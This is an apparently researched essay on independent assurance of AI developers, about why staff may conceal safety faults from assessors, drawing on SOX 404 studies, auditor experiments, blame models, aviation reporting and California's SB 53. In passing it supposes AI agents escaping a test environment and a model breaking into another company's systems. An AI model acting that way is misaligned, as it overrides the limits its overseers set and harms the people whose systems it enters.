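The leaders of several AI developers publicly support closer outside scrutiny. According to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft then expressed general support.

Developers' written policies make only conditional commitments to outside evaluation. Anthropic's policy provides for outside parties to evaluate its models "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase. OpenAI promises to work with outsiders "when available and feasible". These conditions let each developer decide when outside evaluation is worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, likewise treats outside assessment as a supplement to the developer's own work, so its approach still relies mainly on the developer's judgement.

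The terms of past assessments are a better guide to which drawbacks of outside assurance matter most to developers. OpenAI has paid outside testers and spent staff time supporting them, but it has kept tight control over what they publish. This suggests that OpenAI worries more about what outsiders reveal than about what they charge. It may want to protect secrets, avoid embarrassment or limit its legal risk, but the terms alone don't show which.

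A chief executive's pledge is also weak evidence of the views of the staff who must carry it out. The chief executive can gain credit for openness immediately, but the engineers who will answer the evaluators' questions may have had no part in the decision.

### Who gains, and who does the work

Finance executives saw a similar split between costs and benefits in their own companies. In FEI's 2005 survey, 94% said that complying with Section 404 cost more than it was worth, but 55% said that it gave investors and other outsiders more confidence, so at least 49% said both. They may have been right that their companies lost money on it, but their departments had to organise the work, which may have influenced their answers, and FEI didn't ask investors whether it was worthwhile.

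A team can reasonably resist an assessment that benefits its company. Suppose an assurance opinion would bring a developer $2 million in extra profit, before subtracting a $500,000 fee and $80,000 for 400 hours of a safety team's time at $200 an hour. The company would gain $1.42 million. But if the team's manager still has to meet the same release deadline, she loses 400 hours of her team's time and gets none of that money. She therefore has good reason to answer the assessor slowly and offer as little as possible.

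The company could remove most of her objection by moving the deadline or paying for temporary help, and either would be a small sacrifice compared with what it gains. A liaison like the one Charnock and colleagues suggest would also take some of the work off her team. They also recommend making a senior employee formally responsible for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. This would shift some of the burden from the engineers who happened to be working on the system to someone with the power to fix the problems.

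Some staff may even want an outsider to look at their work. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may be more open in informal conversation with on-site evaluators, and might mention concerns they haven't raised with management. They list this among the risks to developers, because such conversations can also reveal secrets. But an engineer whose warnings have had no effect could see the chance to talk to an evaluator as the main benefit. An evaluator who confirms her concerns can take them to the board, and a critical report may help her team get the money or time it has requested without success.

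Whether staff see assurance this way probably depends on what the assessor examines. If an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring is poor, staff who have asked for better monitoring gain support for their request, while the team that built it may see only criticism of its work. Staff at the same developer may therefore disagree about whether to welcome outside assessors.

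## Does fear of blame make staff report fewer problems?

Fear of blame probably keeps some problems hidden, but most of the evidence is indirect and comes from auditing. After an accounting failure, American companies that had previously admitted weak financial controls faced more lawsuits and dismissals than those that had claimed their controls were sound. In an experiment, employees were less willing to report serious faults to outside auditors than to internal ones, though loyalty to the company seemed to matter more than fear for themselves. The argument that fear of blame has the same effect at AI developers rests on analogy with other fields.

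If staff don't tell assessors about the worst fault, the assessors may rate a risk too low, even if having to sign an opinion makes them more cautious. Readers who trust the opinion will then make the same mistake.

### Companies that admitted weak controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American companies to report any material weakness, a control fault serious enough that a large misstatement might get through. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated (corrected) their published accounts and that had an identifiable control weakness when they first published them. Only 32.4% had reported the weakness at the time. The others had said their controls were effective, and the share that reported weaknesses fell over the years.

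Some companies presumably hadn't found the fault. Reporting was more common where the auditor had put in more effort, which suggests that a harder search turns up more. But incentives also mattered, as companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from outsiders or paid their auditor larger fees for other services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed their managers or auditor. This fits the idea that fear of blame keeps people quiet, because a new chief executive can present an old fault as a predecessor's mistake. It also fits the simpler idea that newcomers notice more.

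*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) then examined what happened to companies after a restatement. Its sample had 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. About 20% of them (134) had reported a material weakness beforehand. Another 314 admitted one only when they restated, and the remaining 211 didn't explicitly admit one at either time. The 134 are 30% of the companies that admitted a weakness, close to the 32.4% in the earlier study.

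The companies that had reported a weakness fared no better afterwards, and usually worse:

- Shareholders were 5 to 10% more likely to bring a class action.
- The company was 15 to 26% more likely to replace its chief executive or finance chief within a year.
- It was 6 to 9% more likely to change its auditor.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was about 6% more likely to take action, although the evidence for this was weaker.

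The association's summary doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If 30% of companies would otherwise have replaced a top executive, a rise of 15 percentage points would take the figure to 45%, but a relative rise of 15% would take it only to 34.5%.

Rice and colleagues think reporting a weakness makes it hard for managers to claim later that they didn't know about it. In UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Weber says the SEC can pursue a company much more easily if its managers have admitted a problem than if they say it surprised them. An earlier admission also helps investors who sue, because they must prove intent. But companies that had wrongly claimed to have effective controls seldom seemed to face consequences.

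An AI developer could face a similar choice when it writes a system card. If it admits that a safeguard is weak and someone later exploits the weakness, the system card will be evidence that the developer knew about it.

### Did reporting cause the penalties?

Companies that reported a weakness may have had worse weaknesses than other companies. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2017) reports a strong association between material weaknesses and later revelations of fraud. According to the American Accounting Association (2017), fraud came to light about 80–90% more often at companies with reported weaknesses than at companies in general. The association came entirely from weaknesses that gave managers a general opportunity to commit fraud. Investors and boards may therefore have had good reason to treat these companies more harshly.

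Rice and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the stock market responded to the restatement. They also found the same pattern when they looked only at cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting. But a company can have terrible internal controls and a fairly small misstatement, so these adjustments may not capture how bad the controls were. Companies that report weaknesses are also more likely to be in poor financial health, which could lead them to replace their executives anyway.

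Boards may also have dismissed managers for failing to repair a weakness rather than for reporting it. Managers who expect this have a reason to fix the problem, which is what the law is supposed to encourage. They have a reason to stay silent mainly when they doubt that a repair will work or that the company will pay for it.

The sample is also limited to companies that restated. A company that reported a weakness, fixed it and so avoided a restatement doesn't appear in the comparison. The results therefore show how people treated companies after something had gone wrong, but not whether reporting made things less likely to go wrong. Managers deciding whether to report would have to weigh both. Reporting may be the safer choice overall, even though those who report suffer more when a restatement follows.

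I think the results make fear of blame a plausible reason for silence, but they don't show how many managers kept quiet because of it. Rice and colleagues call the lack of enforcement a potential explanation for the missing reports.

### What employees tell insiders and outsiders

An experiment on individual employees tests more directly why people stay silent. Burt (2014), in *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, recruited 85 office workers online who had dealt with auditors. Each imagined working at a fictional company, knowing about four faults in its controls, and awaiting an interview with an auditor who didn't know they had this information. The auditor was a fellow employee in the same building for 38 participants and came from an outside firm for the other 47.

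Participants rated how likely they were to tell the auditor about each fault, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Burt had chosen the first two faults in the table as examples of severe faults and the other two as examples of minor ones.

| Fault | Internal auditor | External auditor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff keep passwords to confidential client data under their keyboards | 5.39 | 4.02 | 1.37 |
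| Sales staff change contract terms without approval | 5.73 | 5.00 | 0.73 |
| Sales staff fail to record discounts | 4.36 | 4.21 | 0.15 |
| Records of meals at company meetings are incomplete | 4.97 | 4.70 | 0.27 |

The kind of auditor made a clear difference for severe faults (one-tailed *p* = 0.001) but not for minor ones. This is a problem for independent assurance because an outside auditor would be most likely to miss the most serious faults.

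Burt also asked participants to rate reasons for holding something back, again on a seven-point scale. Fear of repercussions averaged 4.72 with an external auditor and 4.03 with an internal one. Not wanting to hurt the organisation averaged 4.81 and 4.05. In a statistical model that included both reasons, only the wish to protect the organisation significantly predicted how much people would share. Participants' comments fitted this result. Those facing an internal auditor often said they would report a severe fault to "keep the company safe", while those facing an external auditor worried that it would reflect badly on the company or affect the audit.

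Fear may still matter more than this study suggests. The participants had learned about the faults but hadn't caused them, so they had less to fear than an engineer whose own filter has failed. They also risked nothing by answering honestly, because the job was imaginary. Someone who worries about the company may also worry about keeping a job there, so the two motives are hard to separate in a sample of 85.

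An anonymous interview can protect an engineer's name but not her employer. If she stays silent out of loyalty to the company, a clear instruction from her chief executive to tell the assessor everything may help more than anonymity.

A company could instead let internal auditors question staff and leave the judgement to outsiders. This might uncover more faults, but the auditors may play down what they hear. Burt cites a field study in which internal auditors typically underrated the severity of control faults, and external auditors then overrode them. But he also cites an experiment in which internal auditors became less lenient as they identified more closely with the company. To be safe, the outside assessor would need to see the interview notes as well as the internal auditors' ratings.

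### Pressure on internal auditors

Even if staff tell internal auditors about a fault, executives may keep it out of the report. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). Nearly 55% had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% had been told not to audit a high-risk area. The pressure ranged from budget cuts to threats of dismissal and physical threats.

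These figures don't show how often the auditors gave in. An auditor was counted after a single instruction in a long career, so the survey is consistent with the low average pressure that Eulerich and colleagues found among American internal auditors. The auditors who chose to take part may also have faced more pressure than those who didn't.

The survey also gives staff a reason to distrust auditors. Nearly 32% of the heads of internal audit said someone had directed them to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person. An employee who has seen this happen may reasonably suspect that a friendly audit interview has a hidden purpose. She might prefer an outside assessor if she believes her managers can't direct one.

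### Why AI developers' staff might hold back

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews in which an outsider checks whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. They expect some employees to censor themselves. They draw on research from other fields and don't measure how often AI staff withhold information.

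One reason given for staff silence is fear of retaliation by managers or colleagues. Staff may also expect nothing to change if they speak up, although this was the least important reason for silence in Burt's experiment, where an auditor had asked for the information directly. Confidentiality agreements could deter people who aren't sure what they may tell an outsider. Lawsuits are another worry, because a review could help to establish negligence if it shows that the company knew about a danger and didn't respond.

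Money could also encourage silence. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. For AI staff, that reward could be the release of a model or a rise in the company's value. An engineer who owns shares in her employer may keep quiet about a fault, and her colleagues may expect her to, even if her managers would never punish her for mentioning it.

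Problems that staff have agreed not to mention are especially hard for an assessor to uncover. Suppose five engineers know about a fault and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it in a private interview, regardless of what the others do. An assessor who interviews all five has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If each engineer has only a 10% chance of mentioning it, the assessor's chance falls to 41%, which is still higher than the 10% from interviewing one person. If the five have agreed to say nothing, interviewing them all is no better than interviewing one, and the assessor will have to find the fault in logs or by testing the system.

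Independent review could also lead staff to report more problems. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about failures they haven't shared with senior managers. This seems most likely when staff distrust their managers more than they distrust the reviewer. Burt's participants, by contrast, had no reason to think the company would mishandle what they reported.

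### Who takes the blame when an assured system fails?

Outside assurance may protect directors after a failure, at least if the company has failed before. In *Board liability for cyberattacks*, Frank, Grenier and Pyzoha (2021) asked people acting as jurors to judge a company's directors after a cyberattack. The jurors were more likely to hold the directors liable if the company had already suffered a minor attack. The researchers attribute this to counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge an event by imagining how it might have gone differently. An earlier attack presumably makes it easier to imagine directors who took the warning seriously.

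Directors faced less of this extra liability if the company had responded to the first attack by adopting the American accountants' framework for reporting on cybersecurity, and especially if it had obtained outside assurance. The opposite seems to have happened to companies that reported weak controls. This may be because reporting a weakness shows only that managers knew about it, while adopting the framework and hiring an assessor shows that they also tried to do something. If the same is true of AI, a developer whose agents have escaped a test environment might protect itself better by letting an outsider check the repair than by saying little about the incident.

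But the experiment was about directors, so it doesn't show whether blame shifts to the assessor or to the engineers who supplied the evidence. An assessor's signature might make the directors look careful and lead people to ask who misled the assessor.

Assessors have some reason to worry too. In the restatement data, companies that had already reported a weakness were more likely to change auditors, so auditors who had helped to warn investors may have been more likely to lose the client. But the figures don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, so some of these auditors may have chosen to leave.

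### When silence is the cheaper choice

A sensible employee could decide to hide a fault. Suppose an engineer discovers that a filter she built lets through some dangerous requests. If she says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the fault causes harm and that investigators trace it to her. She would then be blamed and lose pay, reputation and time that she values at 50 units in total. Her expected loss from staying silent is therefore 10% × 50 = 5 units.

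If she reports the fault, she has to do extra work, which counts as a loss of 3. The repair reduces the chance of harm to 4%, but if the filter still fails, her report will prove that she knew about the problem, and the blame will count as a loss of 80. Her expected loss from reporting is 3 + 4% × 80 = 6.2, so she stays silent. Everyone else would prefer her to report, because that would cut the chance of harm by more than half.

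In general, she reports when

*w* + *qR* < *pS*,

where *w* is the cost of the extra work, *p* and *q* are the chances of harm without and with a report, and *S* and *R* are the blame that follows in each case. The restatement study suggests that *R* may be larger than *S* for companies, but it says nothing about the difference between *p* and *q*.

| Change to the engineer's situation | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Her choice |
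|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.2 | Stay silent |
| Protection cuts blame after a report from 80 to 20 | 5 | 3.8 | Report |
| The company gives her time that covers half of the rework | 5 | 4.7 | Report |
| Blame after concealment rises from 50 to 70 | 7 | 6.2 | Report |
| Blame after a report falls to 40 and after concealment rises to 60 | 6 | 4.6 | Report |

With the original amount of rework, equal blame isn't enough to make her report. If she faced blame of 50 whether or not she had reported, either choice would leave her 5 worse off, so she would gain nothing by reporting. People who report a fault have to expect less blame than people who hide the same fault, or the extra work will discourage them from reporting.

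Protection also weakens the engineer's reason to avoid making faults. She originally loses 5 from a fault in her filter, because she hides it. When blame after a report is cut to 20, she reports the fault and loses 3.8, about a quarter less. But reporting lowers the chance that the fault causes harm from 10% to 4%, so protection would increase total harm only if it made her faults more than two and a half times as common.

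### Confidential reporting without blame

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting mistakes without blame. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons and has no power to punish them. The regulator doesn't use the reports as evidence against the people who wrote them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension under certain conditions, but the regulator may still record the breach if it learns of it from another source.

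The system has received more than a million reports, so evidently many people in the industry trust it. But reporting is voluntary, so the total doesn't show how many mistakes go unreported. It doesn't show how much safer the system has made flying either, because aircraft, training and regulation have also improved since 1976.

A similar body could collect reports from several AI developers and warn all of them about a recurring fault. Keeping the writers anonymous would be harder than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but perhaps four people know how a particular filter works, so a report's technical details could identify its author.

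Removing the developer's name would also prevent an assessor from using the report to judge a specific developer's claim, though readers could still learn that such faults exist. For assurance, it would be better to conceal who reported the fault but not which system has it. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews, which would allow this.

Confidentiality makes it harder to hold individuals responsible. An employee who made a careless mistake could receive the same protection as one who made an honest mistake, and people harmed by the fault might never find out who knew about it. Aviation's exceptions for accidents and crimes limit this problem, but they also remove protection when a person has most to fear. The designers of an AI scheme would have to decide, for example, whether an engineer may still report in confidence after a model has broken into another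 company's systems.

Staff might talk more freely if a law firm conducts the review. Homewood and colleagues point out that legal privilege may then protect sensitive conversations and findings from disclosure in court. But people who sue the developer could lose access to evidence of what it knew, and law firms tend to lack the technical knowledge to judge a safeguard themselves.

### Whistleblower protection

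California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, came into force in January 2026 and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a concern, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

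If a protected employee sues and shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter. These requirements could help staff who stay silent because they expect managers to ignore them.

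The protection would do little for the engineer with the leaky filter. The leak may fall well short of a catastrophic risk, and she may not count as an employee responsible for managing such risks. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but it mainly concerns suspected breaches of the law, and a leaky filter may not break any law.

SB 53 also lists who may receive a protected report: the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list an independent assessor. A developer could address this in its contract with the assessor by promising to let staff speak freely and not to punish them for it.

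Whistleblower protection preserves more accountability than a no-blame system. It protects the employee from her employer, but the information can still lead to action against the company, and she may remain responsible for her own misconduct. The main drawback is that a manager may hesitate to discipline an employee who has reported something, even for a reason unrelated to the report. Requiring reasonable cause gives some protection against reckless accusations, but a sincere employee can still be mistaken, and colleagues can lose weeks to the investigation.

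The law is too new for its effects to be clear. A rise in reports wouldn't prove that it had worked, because developers could be having more incidents. Researchers could learn more by seeing how often assessors find serious faults that staff knew about but hadn't reported.

### Penalties for concealment

Rice and colleagues favour stricter enforcement against companies that wrongly claim to have effective controls. Federal law already prohibits misleading statements about material facts, and they think this covers false claims about controls. They concede that enforcement would be difficult because judging controls involves a lot of discretion. A company can nearly always say that it thought a fault was less serious than it turned out to be.

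Investors may punish concealment even when regulators don't. *Board of directors' attributes and aspects of cybersecurity* cites earlier research which found that share prices fell only slightly when companies disclosed a cyberattack, but fell much more when investors discovered one that a company had withheld. But companies may be more inclined to hide their worst attacks, which would make the penalty for hiding them look larger than it is. The loss also falls on shareholders, so an engineer without shares might hardly notice it.

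The chance of proving concealment matters as much as the size of the penalty. In the example, blame for concealment has to exceed 62 before the engineer prefers to report. Suppose she faces the usual blame of 50 whenever the fault causes harm, plus an extra penalty if investigators can prove she knew about it. If they can prove it in only a quarter of cases, the extra penalty has to exceed 48 to add more than 12 on average. If they can prove it in every case, a penalty just above 12 is enough.

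Unlike a promise of no blame, penalties keep people responsible for their mistakes. But they may also discourage staff from looking for faults. Suppose that if the engineer never tests her filter and it causes harm, people will blame her for carelessness rather than concealment, and she will lose only 20. With a 10% chance of harm, she loses 2 on average from a fault she doesn't know about. That is less than the cost of reporting in any row of the table, so even if protection or penalties lead her to report a known fault, she can still be better off not finding it.

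A developer could respond by rewarding staff for finding faults or by making tests a fixed part of the job. If an independent assessor chooses the tests, the engineer will find it harder to stay unaware of faults, because she no longer decides whether anyone looks for them. She might then prefer to test the filter first, while she can still repair it and report the fault herself.
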